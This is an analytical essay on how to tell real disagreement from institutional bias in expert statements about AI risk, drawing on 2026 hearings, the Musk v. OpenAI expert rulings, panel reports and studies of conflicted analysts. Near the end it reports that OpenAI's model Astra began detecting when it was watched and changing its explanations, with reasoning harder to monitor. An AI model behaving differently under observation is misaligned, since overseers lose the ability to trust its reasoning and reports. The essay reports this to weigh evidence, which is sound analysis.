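Witnesses can give opposite impressions of the same trend without saying anything false. Meserole (2026), who leads the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, submitted testimony on AI security to a House subcommittee in June 2026. The witnesses swore to tell "the whole truth" (Tech Policy Press, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Meserole acknowledged that the latest models could find new security flaws on their own, but wrote that their performance did "not reflect a sudden jump in model capability". As evidence he cited a forecast from early 2025, which proved largely right, that scores on a difficult programming test would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent within roughly a year.

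Hobbhahn co-wrote that forecast with three others. In his account of the Senate hearing, he emphasised how steep recent trends were. When asked to speed up the code for training a small model, Anthropic's Claude made it 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. He described this as a roughly 17-fold improvement in less than a year.

Meserole compared the latest models with researchers' predictions, which makes progress sound orderly, while Hobbhahn compared them with the previous year's models, which makes it sound alarming. The comparisons are compatible, because a predictable trend can also be very fast. Each man chose the comparison that suited his institution, though he may also have thought it mattered most. A legislator could have tested their statements by asking Meserole, the industry's witness, how fast the trend was and Hobbhahn, the evaluator, whether it had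 surprised him.

Independent witnesses also rely on figures that companies produce. Hobbhahn told readers that Claude now leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research, up from under 1 per cent in February. That is Anthropic's own measurement. If the company counted generously, an outside expert who repeats the figure makes it sound more independent than it is.

Kokotajlo (2026) published his statement from the same hearing as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. He told the senators that he had resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence in the company and partly so that he could speak more freely. He also guessed there was about a 50 per cent chance that AI companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. Because this forecast has a date, people will eventually be able to see whether he was too alarmed, which they can't do with his phrase "any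 year now" or with Coxon's warning as it stands.

### A paid expert in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Federal civil courts require much more disclosure from a paid expert than the House does. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an expert hired by one side must normally submit a report giving all her opinions and the facts behind them. She must also list her publications from the past ten years, the cases in which she has testified in the past four, and her pay for the current case. The other side can then question her about any of it.

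Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and later sued it for abandoning its charitable mission. His lawyers hired Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, at $5,000 an hour, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). The CSR Journal's *Stuart Russell Testifies for Elon Musk at $5,000/Hour, Highlights AI Risks* reported that the rate applied to up to 40 hours of preparation, which would come to at most $200,000.

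The fee gave Russell a reason to help Musk, and experts who work for one side tend to favour it even when they try to be impartial. But in March 2023 he had signed a letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, and he had long argued for tighter oversight of AI companies, as eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) noted. Musk's lawyers therefore seem to have chosen an expert who already held the views they wanted the jury to hear. The fee could still have affected how he expressed those views.

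Before a jury hears an expert, the judge decides whether the expert is qualified and whether the opinions are relevant and rest on a reliable method. The judge can also exclude evidence that would prejudice the jury more than inform it. OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to exclude Russell's testimony. She ruled on his four opinions in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (March 2026).

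| Russell's opinion | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI is powerful and transformative | Allowed | He was qualified, and it related directly to Musk's case |
| Without more work on understanding and controlling it, AI poses substantial risks | Allowed | The same |
| Companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks | Allowed | He had long experience and cited evidence of huge investments |
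| The risks could become catastrophic if nobody deals with them adequately | Excluded | It cited other people's estimates of the chance of extinction, which he hadn't analysed himself |

OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had put the risk at 1 to 3 per cent a year over ten years, while Musk's lawyers said he had only cited estimates by industry leaders, according to Local News Matters. A yearly risk of 1 to 3 per cent would add up to about 10 to 26 per cent over the decade. Musk's side then confirmed that Russell didn't adopt the estimates as his own. The judge answered that an expert can't simply pass on what other people have said.

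The same order shows that the judge was open to some uncertain numbers. Musk's financial expert, Paul Wazzan, estimated that 50 to 75 per cent of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. She found that he had adequately explained the wide range, and wrote that the question wasn't whether she agreed with him. An AI expert who derived her own estimate of the risk of catastrophe and explained each step might therefore have a better chance than one who quotes a survey, though the judge could still think the estimate too frightening for a jury.

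Because OpenAI had persuaded the court to keep part of Russell's view out of his testimony, jurors heard a milder account of the danger than Musk's lawyers had wanted to present. He told them about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbots that draw some users into psychosis. Someone who read only his testimony might wrongly conclude that one of the best-known experts on AI safety wasn't worried about catastrophe. Anyone who compares what experts say in different settings has to allow for such limits.

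Musk's lawyer Steven Molo objected at trial that the risk of extinction from AI was real, and the judge replied, "I believe you may believe that" (NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*). She told the lawyers that the trial wasn't about AI safety, and that a federal court might hold such a trial one day (Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026)).

OpenAI's lawyers narrowed Russell's testimony further in cross-examination. They established that he hadn't assessed the company's structure or its particular safety policies, according to Punto Informatico's *L'unico esperto AI di Musk al processo avverte sui pericoli dell'AGI*. This helped jurors see how little his evidence bore on OpenAI's conduct. It didn't test whether he was right about AI, since a lawyer only needs to weaken a witness's value to the other side. The jury found against Musk in May, according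 to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), but the verdict was about OpenAI's obligations and doesn't show what the jurors thought of Russell's warnings.

Courts were stricter than the press about second-hand claims from both sides. The judge didn't let OpenAI's witnesses testify that a prominent law firm had independently investigated Sam Altman's dismissal, although OpenAI's directors had publicly relied on that investigation when they answered Toner. She also excluded a former OpenAI executive's social media posts from 17 May 2024 about why he left. These were probably Jan Leike's posts about safety taking a back seat to products. But she allowed questions about an article Toner had co-written, because the statements in it were Toner's own.

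The judge also let OpenAI show the jury evidence about Musk's rival AI company, because his credibility and "potential financial incentives are directly at issue". A House committee asks witnesses for less financial information and leaves its members to find the rest. In court, the opposing side gets the information and has a strong reason to use it, so courts are better at exposing an expert's interests. But litigation is slow and expensive, so few statements about AI risk will ever be examined this way.

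### Reports that many experts write together

Members of a scientific panel try to agree on what the evidence shows, so one member's bias may offset another's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, drew on more than 100 experts. About 30 governments and several international bodies nominated advisers who commented on it, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments more power, since they approve its summaries for policymakers line by line.

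The writers decide what the text says, which protects them from the influence of ministers but not from that of their own funders or employers. The report handles dissent mainly by describing where researchers disagree, which can tell readers more than a compromise would but can also produce false balance.

The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and must disclose their financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, which stops one company or university from dominating. Banning anyone with industry ties would have been difficult. *The Grey Hoodie Project* found such ties among 88 per cent of AI faculty in the university departments it studied. If the panel's members came from similar departments, only about five of the 40 would qualify.

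### "Erring on the side of least drama"

Climate science offers the best-known evidence that experts can understate a danger without being paid to. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) reviewed comparisons of past projections with what later happened. They argued that climate scientists had tended to understate the danger, though sceptics had often accused them of alarmism, and called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama".

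The IPCC's best estimate, for example, was that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year from 1990, but satellites measured a rise of about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Brysse and colleagues also examined predictions about the loss of ozone over the Arctic and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They found that scientists had sometimes predicted too much change, but less often than too little.

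They attributed this to the value scientists place on restraint, scepticism and moderation, which makes them uncomfortable with dramatic results and leads them to demand stronger proof. The accusations of alarmism could have added to this. In Morris's model, an adviser hides a true warning because giving it would confirm her audience's suspicions, even if she has no financial interest.

An estimate that turns out too low isn't necessarily a softened one, because the scientists may have believed it. In 2007, for example, the IPCC told readers that it had left future rapid changes in ice flow out of its main sea level projections. Its authors thought the available models couldn't predict these changes. The omission reflected a gap in knowledge, although anyone who read only the headline numbers would have come away with too mild a picture.

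Brysse and colleagues looked at several kinds of prediction, but they didn't draw a random sample of everything climate scientists had forecast, so their evidence can't show how common underestimates are. Someone who chose other cases could argue that climate scientists tend to overestimate. The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and global surface temperatures rose more slowly between 1998 and 2012 than most climate models had simulated.

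Critics have also objected to assuming that if past reports were too mild, the next one will be too. Its authors may have read the criticism of earlier reports and corrected for it, in which case a reader who also adjusts for mildness would correct twice.

Requiring experts to agree can soften a report, but only under certain conditions. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI disaster at 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent, and all five must agree to every sentence in their report. They can agree that the chance is "at least 2 per cent", which sounds mild, or that it is "no more than 40 per cent", which sounds frightening. If they print both, the report is vague but leans neither way. If they demand stronger proof for alarming sentences than for calming ones, they may print only "at least 2 per cent", and the report leans towards reassurance. The expert who believes 40 per cent then signs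 a statement much milder than her own view, even though nobody paid her and the statement is true.

A panel on AI safety could instead overstate the danger. Many of its members may have joined because they were worried, and they may find it more embarrassing to overlook a danger than to exaggerate one. They would then demand stronger proof for reassuring statements than for alarming ones. Printing the five estimates separately would avoid bias in either direction, but it would make the report less quotable.

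Researchers could test whether a panel's report understates or overstates its members' views by asking them for anonymous estimates before drafting begins. If most members gave higher estimates than the published text implies, the drafting would have softened their view. Climate researchers can no longer run this test on the reports that Brysse and colleagues studied, but the UN panel could arrange it for its next report.

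## Telling real disagreement from institutional bias

If staff at AI developers ("insiders") put the risk of catastrophe lower than other experts do, the gap has four possible explanations. Insiders may have different information. People who already thought the risk was lower may have been more likely to join (selection). Joining may have changed what insiders believe, or only what they say. Each explanation has consequences that researchers could look for.

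| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Different information | The gap shrinks when outsiders see the same evidence |
| Selection | The gap existed before the insiders joined |
| Changed belief | Insiders' private estimates fall after they join, while those of similar people elsewhere don't |
| Changed expression | Insiders give lower estimates in public than in private |

Insiders know things that others don't. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter stated that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024). The signatories were complaining about this, but it also means that an insider who disagrees with outsiders may know more than they do. Since the secret information could be alarming as easily as reassuring,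 this difference in knowledge doesn't predict which group should be more worried.

Experts who change their minds because of new information can look biased from outside. But evidence should also change the views of outsiders who see it, whereas pressure from colleagues or the value of one's shares should affect only the people exposed to them. Honest people may still disagree after sharing evidence, as sceptical and worried forecasters did when they argued for eight weeks and barely converged.

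### Dividing a ten-point gap

In this invented example, researchers ask several groups for the chance of an AI catastrophe.

| Who answers | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Outsiders | 20% |
| Insiders, before they joined | 14% |
| Insiders now, anonymously | 13% |
| Insiders now, in public | 10% |

Insiders' public estimate is 10 points below outsiders'. Selection accounts for 6 of those points, because insiders were already that far below outsiders before they joined. Their private estimate then fell by 1 point (changed belief), and the estimate they give in public is 3 points lower still (changed expression). A critic who says the company silences its staff would be right about less than a third of the gap. But anyone who relied on the public figure would be using an estimate almost a quarter below what the staff privately think.

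Each of the three parts starts where the last ended, so they add up to 10 whether or not the labels are right.

The size of the selection effect depends on which outsiders the researchers choose. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, much AI safety research developed outside universities, and until recently most academics dismissed its concern with human extinction as "very fringe". People at safety nonprofits often joined because they were worried, while some academics may have stayed away because they weren't, so neither group is a neutral standard. If the outsiders were academics who averaged 12 per cent, the public gap would be only 2 points. Selection would be minus 2, meaning the company had hired people more worried than the academics. The figures for changed belief and changed expression would stay the same.

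Applicants may also slant their answers before they join. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who left a rating agency to work for a company they had rated. These analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before moving. The study found no evidence that they inflated other companies' ratings, so general optimism is an unlikely explanation.

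An AI researcher who hopes to work for a developer could likewise tone down her stated views in advance. If the recruits in the example privately thought 17 per cent when they said 14, selection would account for only 3 points and changed belief for 4. Statements the recruits made before they considered applying would be a better baseline.

The hope of a job can give people a reason to be accurate as well as a reason to be lenient. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf 2019) followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and their 24,406 ratings. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 5.5 percentage points more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank. General optimism didn't improve their chances, but optimism about one bank's deals made them more likely to join that bank. ProMarket reported that departing analysts' ratings of their future employers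 also became less accurate just before they left. An evaluator who wants to work at an AI company may therefore have a reason to do careful work in general but be lenient toward that company.

People who have left a company can speak more freely, but their views may not be typical. Suppose 100 people joined the company and 10 have since left. If those 10 put the risk at 40 per cent and the remaining 90 put it at 10 per cent, the average for all 100 is 13 per cent. Comparing that average with the 10 per cent that current staff give in public would make current staff seem to be understating their real estimate by 3 points, even though they are saying exactly what they think.

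The departing staff whom journalists hear about are probably even less typical, because people who leave for ordinary reasons, such as a shorter commute, rarely announce it in the press. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* described two people who resigned within a week in February 2026. In The New York Times, Zoë Hitzig criticised OpenAI's plans for advertising. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, wrote that "the world is in peril".

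Learning on the job causes a different problem, because the 1-point change in belief is a net figure. Insiders may have seen test results that should have raised their estimate by 5 points, while their colleagues' optimism lowered it by 6. The bias would then be much larger than the change. Reassuring test results could also explain the whole 1-point drop without any bias. Nobody can tell from the estimates alone which explanation is right.

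### Six possible tests

Researchers could use six tests to separate these explanations. The table lists the results that would count for or against the claim that people who depend on a developer soften what they say. The same tests apply in reverse to campaigners suspected of overstating the danger.

| Test | AI data now, and who holds them | Would suggest bias | Would count against bias |
|---|---|---|---|
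| Same person before and after a move | Scattered public writing; survey teams hold some repeated answers | Movers' estimates fall without new evidence, and those of similar people who stayed put don't | Both groups change alike |
| Private against public statements | Public statements are plentiful; companies hold most of the private ones | The same person is milder in public on the same question | The two match |
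| Later outcomes | Some dated forecasts are public; developers hold most incident records | Staff underestimate problems with their own company's models but not with rivals' | Staff judge both equally well |
| Blind or random assignment of reviewers | Nobody seems to have published a trial; evaluators and developers hold the test records it would need | Reviewers are milder when they know the evidence comes from a company they depend on | Knowing the company makes no difference |
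| Conclusions fixed before the results | Developers publish some risk thresholds; evaluators hold any plans for wording | Most departures from the plan suit the company | Departures are rare or go both ways |
| Drafts against published reports | Evaluators and developers hold the drafts; a few edits are public | The company's comments soften the text without adding facts | The edits correct errors in both directions |

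### The same person before and after a move

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia show how to run the first test. They looked at analysts who went to work for companies they had rated, and compared each analyst's ratings with those of other agencies, because an analyst might raise a company's rating when its finances improve. If she raises the rating by two steps before joining the company and another agency raises it by one, improved finances probably explain only one step.

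Some AI experts published their views before joining a company, which gives readers a baseline for comparing what they say later. Joe Carlsmith, the recruit who debated whether to accept Anthropic shares, did this just before he started there. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in "double-digit" percentages. He also wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for safely building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He thought he was substantially more worried about AI escaping human control than Anthropic's typical employee. If he writes in 2028 that the danger is modest, readers will be able to ask what changed his mind.

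His post is an imperfect baseline. He had already accepted the job, and he showed the post to both employers' communications staff before publishing it, though he said he spoke only for himself. "Double-digit" also covers everything from 10 to 99 per cent, so his estimate could fall from 60 to 15 per cent and still fit the description. A dated number with a defined outcome would be a better baseline.

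Carlsmith also explained why a change of mind might not be due to bias. He knew that people tend to absorb the views around them, and he planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with Anthropic. But he wouldn't rule out learning things that moved him closer to his new colleagues' views. If we count every such change as bias, we will mislabel the ones that come from learning.

Views also change when nobody changes jobs. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, wrote to all 352 respondents to a 2016 AI Impacts survey and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. In 2016 the group gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2062. Three years later, the date was 2076. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but if one company had hired all 49 in 2016, people could have wrongly blamed it for the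 14-year shift.

A study of movers therefore needs a comparison group of people who did not move, and far more than 49 participants. If 10 of the 49 had joined AI companies, the estimate would be based on those 10. A follow-up survey could also lose many of the people who had joined companies. Among researchers whom Zhang and colleagues contacted for the first time, those at universities were more likely to answer than others.

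### Private against public statements

The best-known comparison of private and public statements is *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017), which examined 187 of the oil company's documents. These included internal papers, scientific articles and "advertorials" (paid advertisements that look like opinion pieces) in The New York Times. Among documents that took a position, 83 per cent of peer-reviewed papers and 80 per cent of internal documents accepted that climate change was real and caused by people. Only 12 per cent of the advertorials did, while 81 per cent expressed doubt.

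Scientists are often right to express doubt, so Supran and Oreskes needed a rule for when doubt was reasonable. They excused any doubt that the planet was warming in documents from 1990 or earlier, and any doubt about the human cause in documents from 1995 or earlier. Those were the years when the IPCC reached its conclusions on the two questions. One author coded all the documents, and both independently coded a random sample of 36. They agreed on the overall position of 89 per cent of the documents in the sample, so the result doesn't depend heavily on one person's reading.

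ExxonMobil's vice-president Vijay Swarup objected that the study covered less than 3 per cent of the company's advertorials and blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until they merged. The second objection matters for any test that compares internal papers with public statements, because if Exxon wrote the frank internal papers and Mobil wrote the advertisements expressing doubt, neither company necessarily contradicted itself.

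In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered that at most 4 per cent of the advertorials took a position on human-caused warming, so they needed only a small share. They then examined 1,448 advertisements and concluded that Exxon and Mobil had each misled the public. They also cited a 1983 Mobil report that discussed how burning fossil fuels could warm the planet and warned that governments might restrict fuel use. The report noted considerable scientific uncertainty, and Supran and Oreskes accept that this was fair at the time.

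Researchers could already do half of a similar study of AI by comparing what a developer writes about the same risk in its scientific papers, system cards, advertisements and submissions to legislators. A commenter on Carlsmith's post suspected a mismatch at Anthropic, based on an impression that many employees shared his worries but the company's lobbying didn't reflect them. The other half of the study would need internal messages, which mostly become public through leaks or lawsuits. The public ones are a biased sample, because people leak the most embarrassing messages and lawyers quote those that help their case.

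AI also has no equivalent of the IPCC's two dates. Experts still disagree about the chance of catastrophe, so nobody can name a year after which public doubt became unreasonable. The test would work better for narrow questions, such as whether a company's staff knew a safeguard was failing when the company told customers it worked.

Private statements don't always reveal what people believe. An engineer who wants more staff for her safety team may exaggerate a danger to her manager and then describe it accurately in public. A gap between a person's private and public statements shows that at least one of them misrepresents what the person believes, but researchers need other evidence to tell which.

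### Later outcomes

Share recommendations are easier to check than warnings about AI, because the price soon rises or falls. Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied 391 companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. The bank that manages such a sale, called the underwriter, earns large fees and wants the company's future business, so its analysts have a reason to recommend the shares.

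Shares that an underwriter's analyst recommended buying did about 5 per cent worse than the market on average over the next year, while those recommended by analysts at other banks did about 13 per cent better. Investors seemed to allow for some of the bias but not all of it, since prices rose by 2.7 per cent when an underwriter made a recommendation and by 4.4 per cent when another bank did.

At 12 of 14 banks, recommendations of the bank's own clients did worse than its recommendations of other companies. Michaely and Womack could therefore reject two innocent explanations. If the underwriters' analysts had known more about their banks' clients, their recommendations of those clients should have done better. If they had simply been worse analysts, their recommendations of other banks' clients should have been just as poor.

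Michaely and Womack could not decisively separate deliberate bias from selection, because a company may choose the bank whose analysts honestly think most highly of it. The analysts could also have become sincerely attached to companies they had helped to sell. Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals to choose between selection and deliberate bias. Twenty-three chose deliberate bias, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking. The bankers' answers are somewhat more credible because they reflected badly on their own industry, but a poll can't show why the analysts made their recommendations.

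Spindler (2006), in *Conflict or Credibility*, argued instead that these conflicts of interest helped investors. A company may hesitate to share good news directly because it could be sued if the news turned out to be wrong. He thought a recommendation from the company's own bank was a credible way to pass the news on. This claim is hard to reconcile with the poor returns that Michaely and Womack found, although Spindler also thought the arrangement made banks work harder for their clients.

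The banks used for comparison may not have been independent either. Agrawal and Chen (2008) pointed out in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* that a bank that doesn't work for a company today may hope to do so later. The gap between underwriters and other banks could therefore understate the bias. An evaluator without access to OpenAI may also hope to get it, so it isn't a neutral standard for judging evaluators who have access.

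Researchers can't wait for human extinction to test predictions about it, but they can check many smaller predictions about AI. They could ask staff at several developers to forecast how many serious incidents each company's models will cause in the next six months. Suppose Anthropic's staff correctly predicted four incidents for OpenAI's models, but predicted two for their own and five happened. They would seem to be biased toward their own company, especially since they know its models best and should forecast their incidents more accurately. If they underestimated both companies' incidents equally, general optimism would be a better explanation.

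Such a study would need many forecasts, because a single surprise can make a careful forecaster look foolish. It would also need someone other than the developers to decide what counts as an incident. Kempf could check the Moody's analysts against later corrections because a separate team at the agency made them. She also checked the analysts against investors' losses, which nobody at Moody's controlled.

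### Blind or random assignment

Random assignment, as in Murrie's experiment and the Gujarat audit reform, is the strongest of these tests because it rules out selection. Blinding would add another safeguard. One reviewer could read the records from a safety test without knowing which company's model produced them, and another could read the same records knowing the company.

A reviewer who works with AI every day might recognise a model from its style, so researchers would have to ask the blinded reviewers to guess the company and check how often they were right. Finding enough reviewers would also be hard. A simple trial needs about 64 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Asking each reviewer to judge several sets of records would reduce that number.

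The state of AI evaluation makes small biases harder to detect. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that testing several AI agents together introduces many more sources of variation than testing a single model. "It's a mess," she said. If honest reviewers reach very different conclusions about the same system, a modest bias from knowing which company is behind it could go unnoticed among those differences.

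Randomly assigning evaluators to real companies would require someone with the authority to do it. A regulator helped with the Gujarat experiment, but outside evaluators of AI currently work without uniform rules, as NPR noted. The blinded version could happen much sooner because it needs only old test records and willing reviewers.

### Conclusions fixed before the results

An evaluator could choose the wording of her conclusion before she knows the result. For example, she might write that she will call a model "dangerous in the hands of a novice" if it completes at least 15 of 50 tasks. If the model completes 17 and she calls it "moderately capable", readers can ask why.

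Forecasters have taken a similar approach. Zhang and colleagues published a plan for analysing their survey of AI researchers but then combined the forecasts in a different way. They disclosed the change, explained why they thought the new method was more accurate, and also ran the original one. Both methods gave nearly the same year for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI, so readers could see that the change hadn't produced this result.

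A single departure from a plan is weak evidence of bias, but a pattern of them can be stronger evidence. If an evaluator changed her planned wording 10 times and 9 of the changes suited the company, chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to the company only about 1 per cent of the time. New facts could still explain the pattern, so she would need to record her reason for each change.

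This method can't prevent bias in the plan itself, because an evaluator who wants a mild result can set the threshold at 40 tasks. It also works badly for surprising discoveries, which are often the ones the public most needs to hear about. For example, nobody would have written a conclusion in advance about hundreds of AI agents joining an attack on Hugging Face.

### Drafts against published reports

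The Google paper that Reuters saw in 2020 is the best-known case in AI of a draft being softened after a company's review, but one paper can't show how often this happens. Measuring that would require the first and last versions of many reports, along with the companies' comments. Evaluators hold these documents and may have promised to keep them confidential.

Evaluators make some mistakes that are unfair to the company, so the company's comments will soften some sentences in their report. Researchers could compare the company's comments with those of experts who have no stake in the report. If the company's comments softened 30 of the 40 sentences they changed and the independent experts' comments softened 20 of 40, the difference would suggest pressure from the company. Readers would also want to know how many changes corrected a factual error.

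Evaluators might write milder first drafts if they knew that researchers would later study them. A draft also can't include what nobody told the evaluator. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues feared their phones would be searched for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account. If he is right, some reports will leave out evidence even if nobody changes the first draft.

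### Bad reasons to reject an argument

Evidence that a speaker is biased doesn't show that her argument is wrong. Rejecting or accepting a claim only because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. If a tobacco company's scientist finds an arithmetic mistake in a paper about cancer, the paper still needs correcting.

The dispute over ExxonMobil shows how to avoid this. Each side had financial ties that the other could point to. Swarup relied partly on a review by Kimberly Neuendorf, an expert in the kind of document analysis that Supran and Oreskes used. Supran and Oreskes replied that ExxonMobil had paid her for the review and that Swarup hadn't disclosed this. Their own study had received money from Harvard and the Rockefeller Family Fund, and they had earned fees for speaking and writing about it.

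Supran and Oreskes settled whether 36 advertorials were enough by examining 1,448 advertisements. Knowing about these payments could not have settled it. Swarup's employer had an obvious interest in discrediting their study, but his objection led to a better study. If they had ignored him because of his employer, the evidence against the company would have been weaker.

The same rule applies to warnings from AI companies. Max von Thun directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He said in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held". But he also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper competitors, many of them Chinese, and stricter rules could slow those competitors down. A company's warning can be sincere and true even if the company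 profits from it. Von Thun's view also suits his organisation's campaign, but that doesn't make it wrong.

A speaker's interests matter when listeners have to take her word for something. If an employee publishes a proof that a safeguard can fail, anyone with the skill can check it, and her salary is irrelevant. But if she says she has read the internal records and found nothing worrying, her audience can only rely on her judgement. Her salary is then a reason to give her statement less weight, but not a reason to assume the opposite.

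### Judging a single statement

Most readers will never have the data for any of the six tests, but they can still ask some of the same questions. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI reported that the share of bad outcomes in one of its safety tests fell from 18.8 per cent with an earlier model to 3.4 per cent with Astra. OpenAI ran the test itself and benefits from the result. It also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and that the model had begun to detect when people were watching it and change its explanations. OpenAI had less to gain from this admission, and it gives readers a reason not to treat 3.4 per cent as a measure of how Astra behaves when nobody is watching.

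The questions below can help readers decide how much weight to give a statement from any side, but they can't show whether the statement is true.

| Question | Give it more weight if | Give it less weight if |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone else check it? | The speaker publishes the data and the method | Only the speaker and her institution have seen the evidence |
| Is it precise enough to be wrong? | It gives a number, a date or a clear definition | It says only that there are "real risks" or "strong safeguards" |
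| What did the speaker say before this job or grant? | She held the same view, or explains what changed her mind | Her view moved towards her institution's without explanation |
| What could she gain or lose by saying it? | It could cost her something | It helps her institution raise money, sell products or avoid criticism |
| Who could change it before publication? | Nobody, or the speaker describes the changes | The company approved the text and the changes are secret |
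| Do people with different interests agree? | Both a developer's critics and its staff accept it | Support comes only from people with the same employer or donor |
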